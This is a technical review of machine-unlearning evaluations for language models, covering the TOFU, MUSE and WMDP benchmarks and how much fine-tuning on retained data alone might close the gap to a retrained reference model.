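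Tables of TOFU results often have a row with "GD" in its label, but in the five papers discussed here, none of these rows shows the effect of fine-tuning on retained data alone. The label is confusing because "GD" could stand for gradient descent, which would be a fair name for that baseline. In the paper on embedding-corrupted prompts it means gradient difference, and it appears to mean the same in *Stable Forgetting* (2025). *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) does use "GD" for ordinary training on the retain set, but only as an addition to another method, as in "GA+GD". *FIT to Forget* defines "GA+GD" in the same way, as gradient ascent plus the ordinary loss on retained data. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) has four such combinations in its TOFU tables, including "NPO_GD".

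Liu, Wang and colleagues report a baseline called "Fine-tune", but for copyrighted text. They trained OLMo-7B, an open language model, on BBC news articles and separately on a Harry Potter novel, then measured how far each method's output was from the reference's on four measures of similarity to the original text. "Fine-tune" reduced the average distance from 71.2 to 48.5 (32%) for the news articles and from 74.7 to 7.9 (89%) for the novel. If this is the plain baseline, as its name suggests, it did poorly on the news articles and very well on the novel, so the single missing result on TOFU would not have settled much.

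### Training on unrelated web text

Rezaei and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the baseline. Their method uses a stored earlier checkpoint of the model to estimate the forget set's effect, then subtracts that estimate. They wanted to know if this still works when the model has since learned other things. They taught a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, about the TOFU authors, then trained it for two epochs on about 20 million tokens of C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. The reference model learned about only the retained 90% of the authors before the same C4 training.

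This extra training had no forgetting term, but it differs from retain-only fine-tuning because the web pages contain no information about the retained authors either, so nothing in the training preserves the model's knowledge of them. It also lasted far longer than TOFU's compute rule would allow.

After the C4 training, the model's ROUGE score on the forgotten authors was 0.49, compared with 0.38 for the reference. How much of the gap to the reference the training closed depends on the small model's starting score. If it started at 0.99, as a larger Llama model did in the same paper, the training closed (0.99 − 0.49) / (0.99 − 0.38), or 82%, of the gap. If it started at 0.71, as the paper's OLMo model did, the training closed 67%. Either share would be large for a method that doesn't use the forget set.

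But the small model also lost knowledge of the other authors. Rezaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to match each answer about a retained author to the closest of several candidates. GPT-4o matched only 66% of the small model's answers to the true answer or the reference's answer, compared with 100% for the larger Llama model, which had no C4 training. The small model had not completely forgotten the authors it was meant to forget, either. GPT-4o still matched 52% of its answers about them to the true answer, and the forget quality was about 10⁻¹².

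This looks like the catastrophic forgetting that early unlearning researchers hoped for, in which new material displaces old material of every kind. Retain-only fine-tuning on TOFU would train the model again on the 180 or more retained authors that it forgot during the C4 training. That should preserve its knowledge of them much better, but it may also preserve its knowledge of the authors it is meant to forget, because their profiles have the same format and much the same vocabulary.

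### The size of the gap, and gradient difference as a rough guide

The same papers show how much there is to forget, and how much of it gradient difference removes when the forget set is 10% of the authors. "Leakage" in the table is the share of forget-set questions for which GPT-4o judged that an answer revealed specific information to be forgotten. Direct questions name the author, while indirect ones only hint at the author's identity.

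| Study and model | Measure | Target | Reference | Gradient difference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 90% |
| Rezaei and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | ROUGE | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Rezaei and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | GPT-4o picks the true answer | 81% | 1% | 55% | about 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Leakage, direct questions | 98.25% | 23.75% | 0% | 132% |
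| Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Leakage, indirect questions | 15.6% | 3.6% | 2.05% | 113% |

The two OLMo rows describe the same model after the same unlearning. Its ROUGE score is most of the way to the reference's, yet its answer is still closest to the true one on more than half the questions. The Carmen Montenegro example shows that slight damage to the wording can lower ROUGE even if the fact survives. However, GPT-4o's figure makes the gap look as wide as possible, because the candidates it chooses from include the reference's own answer, so the reference scores almost perfectly by construction.

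In Kim and colleagues' run, gradient difference removed all leakage on direct questions but also cut the model's ROUGE score on the retained authors from 0.995 to 0.540. The unlearned model's answers to the direct questions were so odd that the reference model assigned them almost no probability. The shares above 100% are therefore an overshoot caused by damage to the model.

On the 1% split, no method in the original paper raised the forget quality of Llama-2-7B above 0.01, and doubling the epochs for a smaller model, Phi-1.5, did not lift any method above 0.05. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise found that the four original methods forgot very little at this size. This isn't surprising with about six updates. Yet *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports a gradient ascent run that lowered ROUGE on the forgotten authors to 0.49 and answer probability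 to 0.23, so the settings evidently make a large difference even for the same method on the same split.

Gradient difference is the baseline plus a forgetting term, so it may seem to set an upper limit on how much the baseline can forget. If six updates with that term cause little forgetting, six updates on the same retained pairs without it should cause less.

This is a sensible guess about matched runs, but it isn't a strict bound, partly because the runs need not be matched. A long run of retain-only fine-tuning at a high learning rate could cause more forgetting than a short run of gradient difference at a low one. The retain and forget terms also affect each other. Maini and colleagues saw forget quality rise sharply under gradient difference while model utility collapsed, then fall back as utility recovered. One explanation is that training on the retained authors was undoing some of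 the forgetting. If so, the retain term alone could even strengthen the model's knowledge of the forgotten authors, and we can infer little about the size of its effect from the final score of gradient difference.

### What the reference knows about authors it never met

Kim and colleagues' reference model leaked information on 95 of the 400 direct questions (23.75%) about authors who were not in its training data. One of these questions was what inspiration an invented author, Elvin Mammadov, drew from his home city of Baku. The correct answer includes the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. Although the reference model had never trained on any text about Mammadov, its answer included the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere.

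That answer could be guessed from enough other TOFU profiles. GPT-4 tends to give authors from colourful cities the same kind of inspiration, and the 180 retained authors are enough for a model to learn the pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that matching the reference is not a sufficient goal, since a model that matches it could still reveal such facts. That is a fair objection for a company that has promised to suppress certain facts. But the reference is still the right comparison for measuring whether the influence of some training data is gone, because a model can guess a fact correctly without having been trained on it.

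Accounting for this leakage raises the baseline's score. If retain-only fine-tuning reduced leakage on direct questions from 98.25% to 90%, it would have removed 8.25 of 98.25 points, or 8%, measured against a goal of zero. Measured against the reference, it would have closed 8.25 points of a 74.5-point gap, or 11%. That increase is too small to turn a poor result into a good one.

It matters more which questions the improvement comes from. Retain-only fine-tuning uses the same 180 authors that the reference was trained on, so it reinforces the same answering patterns, and the model should keep answering the Mammadov question about as well as before. The 95 questions that the reference answers correctly therefore can't be used to tell whether the model has forgotten anything. Scoring only the other 305, which can reveal forgetting, would test the baseline more cleanly than any average over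 all 400.

### The trouble with forget quality

The retained authors also affect forget quality, where the consequences are stranger. Maini and colleagues checked the measure by comparing the reference with two other versions of Llama-2-7B: the target model, and the original language model, which had never trained on any TOFU author. Their appendix gives a formula for the test, which for two models answering the same n questions simplifies to

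```
p  ≈  2 · exp(−n · D²)
```

Solving it for D shows how far apart the models really were in each comparison:

| Forget set | Questions (n) | Target model: p | Target model: D | Original language model: p | Original language model: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 200 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.41 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 400 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.13 |

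The target model is furthest from the reference on the 1% split, yet its p-value is by far the highest there. This is because the test can detect a much smaller difference with the 10% split's 400 questions than with the 1% split's 40. To reach a p-value of 0.05, a method has to bring D below about 0.30 on the 1% split and below about 0.10 on the 10% split. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across splits. A baseline that did nothing would score about fifteen orders of magnitude better at 1% than at 10%.

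The original language model has no information about the forgotten authors, yet it scores below 0.05 on the two larger splits. Maini and colleagues write that the test cannot distinguish it from the reference, but by their own threshold this is true only of the 1% split. Unlike the original model, the reference has learned from the retained authors what a TOFU answer usually looks like. Retain-only fine-tuning would avoid this penalty because it keeps that knowledge, but it has a different problem because it starts from a model that has also learned the forgotten authors' facts.

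The p-value also makes the share of the gap closed nearly meaningless. If retain-only fine-tuning raised the forget quality of Llama-2-7B on the 10% split from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, it would close almost none of the gap on a linear scale, where the reference scores 1 when compared with itself, but 47% on the logarithmic scale that many papers use for their charts. Measured by the distance D, which would fall from 0.33 to 0.24, it would close 27%. The last figure is the most defensible because it doesn't depend on the number of questions.

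Results for the same kind of method also vary widely between papers. On the 1% split, *Distribution Preference Optimization* reports a forget quality of 0.27 for gradient ascent with a retain term, a clear pass, whereas Maini and colleagues never got a Llama model above 0.01 with any method.

A rise in forget quality doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten anything. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B on the 1% split. Forget quality, measured as the logarithm of the p-value, rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still repeated the original sentences word for word when asked about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an author it was supposed to forget. It named two of his books and gave his parents' occupations (a florist and a game developer).

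The test did not detect this because it uses the reworded answers, which gradient ascent had made less likely without removing the originals. When Cho and colleagues recalculated the score with the original answers, it dropped to −31.05. That number is a little suspicious, because 40 questions per model cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²³. The paper states that its logarithms are base 10, but they may be natural logarithms, in which case the order of the results would be the same.

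Retain-only fine-tuning could have the same problem. It trains the model on one wording of each retained answer, which might shift the probabilities of reworded answers in general, including those about the forgotten authors. Forget quality would then rise or fall even though the model could still recite that Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist.

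## Forgetting news articles and novels in MUSE

*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses long passages of real text, whereas TOFU's forget set consists of short, invented answers. In the News part of the benchmark, a model has to forget BBC articles, and in the Books part, the Harry Potter novels. Lee and colleagues did not test retain-only fine-tuning, and the later MUSE studies discussed below don't report it in their main results, so we can't compute how much of the gap it closes. The published numbers do show how large the gap is, and they give some reason to expect that a model fine-tuned this way would forget the wording of the texts before the facts in them.

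### The target, the reference and the four scores

The News part starts from Llama-2 7B, which was released before the articles were published and so was not trained on them. The Books part starts from ICLM-7B, whose training data did not include the novels. Lee and colleagues made each target model by fine-tuning the starting model for five epochs on the forget and retain sets together. They made the retrained reference by fine-tuning the same starting model on the retain set alone.

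In News, MUSE randomly assigns each article to the forget set, the retain set or a holdout set that neither model trains on. In Books, the forget set is the text of the novels and the retain set is pages from the Harry Potter FanWiki, an online encyclopedia written by fans.

Four of the six evaluations score a single unlearned model. The other two repeat the process with larger forget sets and with several removal requests in a row. For verbatim memory, the model receives the opening of a forget-set passage, and ROUGE measures how closely its continuation matches the real one. For knowledge memory, the model answers questions about the forget set. GPT-4 wrote these questions, and every answer is a short phrase copied from the text. One question is what percentage of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023 came from the US (69%). For utility, the model answers the same kind of questions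 about the retain set.

Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on the forget set. It uses a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which looks at how unlikely the model finds the most surprising words in a passage. The test compares forget-set passages with holdout passages:

```
AUC(model)  =  chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar
               to the model than a random holdout passage

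                     AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)
privacy leakage  =  ─────────────────────────────────  × 100
                             AUC(retrained)
```

Leakage is the difference between the unlearned model's AUC and the reference's, as a percentage of the reference's AUC. On News, the reference has an AUC of 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The target model's AUC is almost 0, because nearly every article it trained on looks more familiar than the unseen ones, so its leakage is (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or about −100%. A large positive value means the forget set looks less familiar than text the model has never seen, which also reveals that the model was trained on it.

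| Score | News, target | News, reference | Books, target | Books, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory | 58.4 | 20.8 | 99.8 | 14.3 |
| Knowledge memory | 63.9 | 33.1 | 59.4 | 28.9 |
| Privacy leakage | −99.8 | 0.0 | −57.5 | 0.0 |
| Utility | 55.2 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 74.5 |

The references score about half as high as the target models on knowledge (52% on News and 49% on Books), although they never trained on the forget set. On the verbatim measure, they reach only 36% and 14% of the target models' scores. These scores include some partial credit, because ROUGE counts any words that match in the right order.

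The knowledge gap is only about 31 points in both parts, and the test is noisy. Lee and colleagues put the 95% interval for the News target's knowledge score at 58.7 to 69.0. A baseline that lowered the score by five points would close a sixth of the gap but stay inside that interval, although comparing the two models question by question should reduce the error. The verbatim test on Books is much more precise. Its interval is 99.8 to 99.9, and the gap is 85.5 points.

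*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) casts doubt on whether MUSE supports any robust conclusions, because its questions cover only a very small part of the text a model has to forget.

### Eight methods and a missing baseline

All eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested use the forget set, and four of them also use retained data:

| Method | What it does with the forget set | What it does with retained data |
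|---|---|---|
| GA | gradient ascent | nothing |
| GA_GDR | gradient ascent | trains on it normally |
| GA_KLR | gradient ascent | keeps predictions close to the target model's |
| NPO | lowers the text's probability, easing off as it falls | nothing |
| NPO_GDR | same as NPO | trains on it normally |
| NPO_KLR | same as NPO | keeps predictions close to the target model's |
| Task Vector | trains on it further, then subtracts the resulting change in weights | nothing |
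| Who's Harry Potter (WHP) | trains a second model on it further, then steers predictions away from that model's | nothing |

GA_GDR is gradient difference under another name, but Lee and colleagues report no run without its forgetting term.

Later researchers have mostly added new methods to this list. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) compares several forgetting terms, each paired with a second term to protect the model's abilities, and *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) does much the same on News. The main results in *RA²* (2026), *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) and *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) have no row for fine-tuning on retained data only either, and Rezaei and colleagues did not include it among the competing methods they tested on Books. Someone may have run this baseline elsewhere, but the "Retain" rows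 in *Unilogit* and *GROM* show the retrained reference model, like TOFU's "retain model".

The missing experiment would be short. Each update in MUSE processes 32 passages of 2,048 tokens. If an epoch means one pass through the forget set, as it does in TOFU, the maximum of ten epochs is about 120 updates on News and 170 on Books. Lee and colleagues timed gradient ascent, which also computes only one loss, at 4.14 seconds per update on eight A40 graphics cards. At that speed, the baseline would take about eight minutes on News and twelve on Books, not counting evaluation.

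Such a run would also be a fairer test than the roughly six updates that TOFU's rules allow on its smallest split. MUSE sets aside retained text for training, separate from the text used for the utility questions. This training text has 1.6 million tokens for News but only 0.2 million for Books. In ten epochs, the model would go through the retained news articles about five times and the wiki pages about 55 times.

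### What the fan wiki rehearses

The wiki covers the same characters, spells and events as the novels, which is why Batorski and colleagues describe Books as the harder, "entangled" part of MUSE. One of the sample wiki pages is a list of spells. Training on it should help a model answer which spell opens a lock, even if the question comes from the novels it is supposed to have forgotten. Another sample question asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son. The answer is "There's more in the frying pan", a line that an encyclopedia is unlikely to include.

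This overlap keeps the raw knowledge score up, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the share of the gap closed. The reference model was also trained on the wiki, so questions that the wiki answers add nothing to the gap. The same is true of questions that the reference model in TOFU could guess.

Rehearsal could still hurt the baseline in two ways. The model had trained on the wiki for only five epochs before, so after 55 passes through the same pages it might have learned more of the wiki than the reference did. Training on one fact may also preserve related ones, so that training on wiki text about Aunt Petunia helps the model retain what she says in the novel. Neither effect has been measured. Lee and colleagues' results don't include a score for ICLM-7B before fine-tuning, so it is also unclear how much of the reference's score of 28.9 comes from the wiki and how much from lucky guesses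 and partial credit.

Methods that combine forgetting with retained data give a hint of what retained data does alone. On Books, *CALIBURN* (2026) reports that adding retained data to an unlearning method improves the model's general usefulness but weakens the forgetting. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), the best weight for the retained-data term in NPO_GDR was 1 on News and 300 on Books. With a weight of 300, the objective looks almost like retain-only fine-tuning, but the small forgetting term can still cause most of the forgetting, so a score for the combination wouldn't show the effect of retained data alone.

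The forget and retain sets in News contain different articles, but the articles come from one source, the BBC, and were split at random. The BBC writes many articles about the same running story. One of the passages Klochkov uses as an example is about a strike by junior doctors in England. If other reports on that strike were in the retain set, training on them would expose the model to much of the same background again.

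Some evidence suggests that the forget and retain sets share more wording in News than in Books. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests a method that sometimes wrongly suppresses correct answers about retained text, and attributes this to names, phrasing and themes that the two sets share. The method cut the retained-knowledge score from 0.569 to 0.380 on News, but only from 0.420 to 0.400 on Books. When Batorski and colleagues switched off a part of their method that spares words common to both sets, their overall score also fell more on News (from 55.5 to 42.1) than on Books (from 76.2 to 72.4). The novels and the wiki describe the same fictional world in different styles, whereas BBC articles use similar language even when they report different events.

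### Why wording might fade before facts

Reciting a passage requires a long run of correct predictions, so small errors add up. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 100-token passage perfectly about 37% of the time. If training on other text lowers that probability to 0.95, the figure drops to 0.6%. At 0.95, a three-token answer to a question would still be correct 86% of the time. ROUGE gives partial credit, so the verbatim score would fall less sharply than this. Facts also tend to appear several times in different words, while the exact wording of a sentence usually appears once.

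This is an argument about what retain-only fine-tuning might do. The measurements all come from methods with a forgetting term:

| Study | Part of MUSE | Method | Verbatim gap closed | Knowledge gap closed | Utility (target's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | News | GA_KLR | 82% | 44% | 44.8 (55.2) |
| Lee and colleagues | News | NPO_GDR | 152% | 30% | 40.5 (55.2) |
| Lee and colleagues | Books | WHP | 96% | 12% | 63.6 (66.9) |
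| Lee and colleagues | Books | Task Vector | 0% | 23% | 64.7 (66.9) |
| Klochkov | News | imitating a smaller model | 101% | −1% | 52.7 (55.2) |

The clearest case is Klochkov's. He trained the News target model to imitate a much smaller one, TinyLlama-1.1B, on the forget set, and stopped when the verbatim score reached the reference's level, so the 101% is by design. By that point the knowledge score had not fallen at all (it went from 64.2 to 64.4). Privacy leakage barely changed either, from −99.8 to −99.5, so the model had stopped reproducing the articles, but they were still almost as easy to identify as training data. Klochkov protected the model's abilities with general web text instead of the retained articles, which means the model kept the facts without much further training on text that repeated them.

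Vasilev and colleagues list 15 runs on News that kept the utility score above 48, compared with 55 for the target model. In 14 of them, the method closed a larger share of the verbatim gap than of the knowledge gap. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments, because many of the differences are small and all the runs use the same questions.

Knowledge can also fall before verbatim recall does. Task Vector closed 23% of the knowledge gap on the Harry Potter novels while leaving verbatim recall intact, but the seven-point drop was hardly more than the sampling error. In two of Vasilev and colleagues' harsher runs, the knowledge score fell below its reference value before the verbatim score reached its own. Utility fell to about 31 and 26 in those runs, so the models had probably become worse at answering questions of any kind.

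On News, NPO alone reduced every memory score and utility to zero within one epoch. With ordinary training on retained articles added, the model still scored 54.6 on knowledge of the forgotten articles after ten epochs, though its verbatim score was only 1.2. Training on the retained articles seems to have preserved the model's ability to answer questions, including questions about the articles it was supposed to forget.

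None of this establishes that retain-only fine-tuning also removes wording before facts. A forgetting term usually acts directly on the wording of the forget set, so the wording naturally degrades first. The baseline never trains on that wording and could leave both wording and facts in place. The nearest published result is the "Fine-tune" baseline by Liu, Wang and colleagues, which did far better on a Harry Potter novel than on BBC articles. Their measures compare the model's output with the original text, so the success on the novel may mean only that the model stopped reproducing it. Even that change can be temporary. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), fine-tuning on unrelated puzzles raised an unlearned News model's verbatim score from 2.53 to 57.27, almost its level before unlearning.

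## Hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining and the WMDP test

TOFU and MUSE first train a model on some text and then test whether it can be made to forget that text. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) instead tests for knowledge that a model already has from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Of the three benchmarks, WMDP is therefore the closest to the case of a developer who wants a model to know nothing about some topic. None of the WMDP papers discussed here reports how an ordinary model scores before and after training on retained text alone. The nearest substitute is an experiment that trained already unlearned models on general web pages, and it suggests that such training has almost no effect on the knowledge WMDP tests.

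### The questions and the texts

WMDP consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid publishing anything dangerous by asking about knowledge that leads towards hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it, and by removing questions that specialists considered sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

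One version of the WMDP paper counts 4,157 questions. Later papers use a set of 3,668, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) divides into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Testers usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and count the most likely letter as its answer, so the model doesn't generate any text. To check that a model has kept its other knowledge, researchers use MMLU, a general-knowledge test that covers 57 subjects and is also four-choice.

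WMDP also includes training text. The biology forget corpus consists of research papers that the experts used to write the questions, and the retain corpus of other biology papers, chosen to avoid the questions' topics. Both cybersecurity corpora come from GitHub. Chemistry has no public forget corpus, so unlearning experiments leave it out.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of their own retain corpora. Their unlearning method worked better when the retained text was very different from the forget corpus, because similar text made the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. Many later researchers have also used Wikitext.

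### Why there is no retrained reference

Unlike in TOFU, where researchers know exactly which question-answer pairs taught the model about an author, nobody knows which documents taught biology to Zephyr-7B, the open chat model used in most of these studies. (It dates from 2023, but *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses it.) The WMDP forget corpus is only a sample of text on the topic. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the forget and retain sets in this kind of unlearning need not come from the model's training data.

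The right reference would be a model pretrained on the same text as Zephyr, except for everything on the hazardous topic. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that such comparisons are usually infeasible for large language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did make one in *Deep Ignorance*, training models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology, but Zephyr has no such counterpart.

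The share of the gap that a baseline closes can't be calculated properly without the score of a reference model that never trained on the hazardous topic. The obvious substitute is the 25% expected from guessing, but this may be too low, because such a model could still use general biology to rule out wrong answers. Zephyr scores 65.5% on biology, so the gap to guessing is 40.5 points, and a baseline that lowered the score by two points would close 5% of it. If the reference model scored 35%, the same two points would close 7% of the gap.

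Some questions may not belong in the test either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a hand check of 128 cybersecurity questions, 20 of which tested knowledge that the raters did not consider dangerous. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, began at 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

```
(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128  ≈  0.30
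```

An ideal unlearning method should therefore stop at about 30% on this part of WMDP.

### A moment of extra pretraining

When the retained text is Wikitext, retain-only fine-tuning is a small amount of further pretraining on encyclopedia articles. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) run their unlearning for 500 updates on batches of four passages, at a learning rate of 0.00005. The passages have at most 512 tokens for biology and 768 for cybersecurity, so a baseline of the same length would train on no more than about 1.5 million tokens. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) uses 800 passages of 512 tokens for one method, or about 0.4 million tokens. Lee, Foote and colleagues put the pretraining of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Zephyr, at 2 trillion tokens. The 1.5-million-token baseline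 would add less than a millionth to that.

There is little reason to expect fine-tuning on Wikitext to displace a whole field of knowledge. The model has probably trained on most of these articles already, so it has little new to learn from them. In TOFU and MUSE, the baseline trains again on the data that the target model learned alongside the forget set, whereas Wikitext covers only a small part of what a language model should retain.

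### The missing control

Li and colleagues' main results compare four unlearning methods on Zephyr, all of which use the forget corpus. Dang and colleagues reuse three of those scores and add their own method. Lee, Foote and colleagues test several more methods on Gemma-2-2B, also without a run that fine-tunes on retained text alone. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) lists "Retain Tuning" among its baselines for RWKU, another benchmark of pretrained knowledge, in which models must forget 200 famous people. But the paper's main table has no row for Retain Tuning.

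The design of the leading method may partly explain the omission. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, grew out of Li and colleagues' original method, which their paper calls CUT in one version. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. One term pushes the activations on forget text towards a random target. The other keeps the activations on retained text where they were:

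```
retained-text term  =  average of ‖activations now − original activations‖²
```

When training begins, the two sets of activations are identical, so this term starts at zero, its minimum. Training without the forgetting term would therefore leave the model essentially unchanged, so the control that makes sense for gradient difference is trivial for RMU. Measuring how ordinary training on Wikitext affects WMDP scores requires a separate run with the ordinary loss.

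The missing control hardly matters for Li and colleagues' own RMU results. RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score by 36 points, and a few hundred updates on Wikipedia articles could not plausibly explain a drop that large. The control matters much more for small effects, such as the reductions of about 3 to 5 points that Hu and colleagues report on the cybersecurity questions. The same number of updates on harmless text might have caused part of those reductions.

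### Web pages after unlearning

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, come closest to running this control. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and a form of gradient ascent, to Zephyr and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the resulting models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. They don't give the learning rate or the number of tokens in the main text, but the training took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

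The researchers also tried to remove a model's knowledge of a whole field, biology. The forget set was Wikipedia's biology articles, which they collected by following its category pages several levels down. The retain set was articles on history, physics and philosophy. They measured the result on ten MMLU subjects related to biology, such as anatomy, nutrition and virology.

| Test | Model | Unlearning method | Original score | After unlearning | After web pages |
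|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Zephyr | Gradient ascent | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| | Zephyr | RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| | Llama | Gradient ascent | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| | Llama | RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr | Gradient ascent | 42.0% | 14.3% | 41.8% |
| | Zephyr | RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% |
| | Llama | Gradient ascent | 46.6% | 1.0% | 47.1% |
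| | Llama | RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% |
| All of biology | Zephyr | Gradient ascent | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| | Zephyr | RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| | Llama | Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| | Llama | RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

All eight WMDP scores ended within two points of the original model's, and most recovered completely within 100 steps. A hundred steps on unselected web pages can hardly have taught a model hundreds of specialist facts, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and another 900 steps did not remove it.

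An ordinary model would presumably also keep its knowledge through the same training. If we treat the final scores as those of models that were never unlearned, the largest fall on WMDP is 0.9 points, or 5% of the distance to chance, for Zephyr on cybersecurity. The largest fall in the whole table is 4.7 points, or 12% of the distance to chance, on general biology. This fall is probably damage left over from RMU, because the other unlearned version of Zephyr had the same web training and recovered fully.

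This is still an inference about a run that Doshi and Stickland don't report. OpenWebText also isn't filtered, so training on it may have reinforced some of the model's knowledge of biology or computer security. Training on text without those subjects might weaken that knowledge slightly more, but the effect would have to be much larger than any in the table to count as forgetting.

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models still scored well below the original model on both parts of WMDP after training on Wikitext. Their scores were already low before this training, so the result shows only that Wikitext failed to restore their abilities. One likely reason is that unlearning methods often use Wikitext to protect the model's normal behaviour, so the unlearned model already handles such articles well and further training on them corrects little.

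### Whether the forget corpus teaches the answers

A baseline that leaves out the forget corpus makes most sense if the tested knowledge comes from that corpus. To check whether it does, Hu and colleagues searched the corpus for words of seven or more characters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

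Many of these matches are accidental. Hu and colleagues examined five, all from cybersecurity, and only one involved related knowledge. In another, the matching word was "address", which meant a memory location in the question and a network device's identifier in the corpus. They estimate that the corpus contains the knowledge needed to answer about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

Five matches are far too few for such a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%, and the upper end would amount to a third of all the cybersecurity questions. The search can also miss real matches, since some answers contain only short words or numbers. Nobody inspected the biology matches closely. They are more likely to be genuine, because the biology corpus contains papers the questions were based on. But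 accidental matches are also more likely in a larger corpus, and this one has 24,453 documents, according to O'Brien and colleagues, compared with 1,000 in the cybersecurity corpus that Hu and colleagues used.

If the estimate for cybersecurity is roughly right, it changes what counts as success. Zephyr scores 42.9% on these questions, 17.9 points above chance. If leaving the forget corpus out of pretraining removed 10–15% of that advantage, the resulting model would still score about 40% or 41%. A baseline that lowered Zephyr's score to 42% would have closed a third to a half of the gap to that model, but only 5% of the gap to chance. The first figure would be relevant to someone who wants to undo the influence of particular documents, while the second matters to a developer who wants the model to lack the hazardous knowledge.

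Leaving out the forget corpus does not necessarily leave out the topic, because the retained text can contain the same facts in other words. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* describes Wikitext as "presumed unrelated" to the forget set. That presumption is reasonable for most Wikipedia articles, but it is not based on a search for overlapping facts.

Some researchers now build the forget text from the questions. *RepSelect* (2026) keeps 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions and uses three paraphrases of each as the forget corpus. *EvoMU* (2026) trains directly on the biology questions, including the answer options. This guarantees that the forget set covers the tested facts, but a model trained on the questions themselves could learn to respond badly to that format while keeping the knowledge. Li and colleagues had deliberately assumed that an unlearning method would not have access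 to the questions.

### Retained text on the same subject

The WMDP retain corpora are a more realistic choice than Wikitext for a developer who wants to remove only the dangerous part of biology, because filtered training text would still contain plenty of ordinary biology. They are also much closer to the forget corpora. Dang and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each corpus and measured how much of the retained text also appears in the forget text:

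| Subject | Single words | Pairs of adjacent words |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 27.5% | 12.3% |

Dang and colleagues consider this a high degree of overlap, but their analysis doesn't include Wikitext for comparison, and any two English documents share words like "the" and "of". The word pairs are more informative, though many of them will be ordinary phrases too. Shared vocabulary also doesn't prove that the texts share facts, since a paper on harmless cell biology can use the same terms as one on a dangerous virus.

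The choice of retained text still had a large effect on unlearning. Dang and colleagues tested their version of RMU at 29 different layers of the model, one at a time. With Wikitext as the retained text, applying it at the seventh layer lowered Zephyr's biology score from 63.7% to 23.7%. With the WMDP retain corpora, the score at that layer was still 62.6%, and it stayed within two points of the original at 26 of the 29 layers. At the other three, it fell to between 28% and 50%, but MMLU also fell, from 58.1% to between 29% and 38%, so the model had lost much of its general ability as well.

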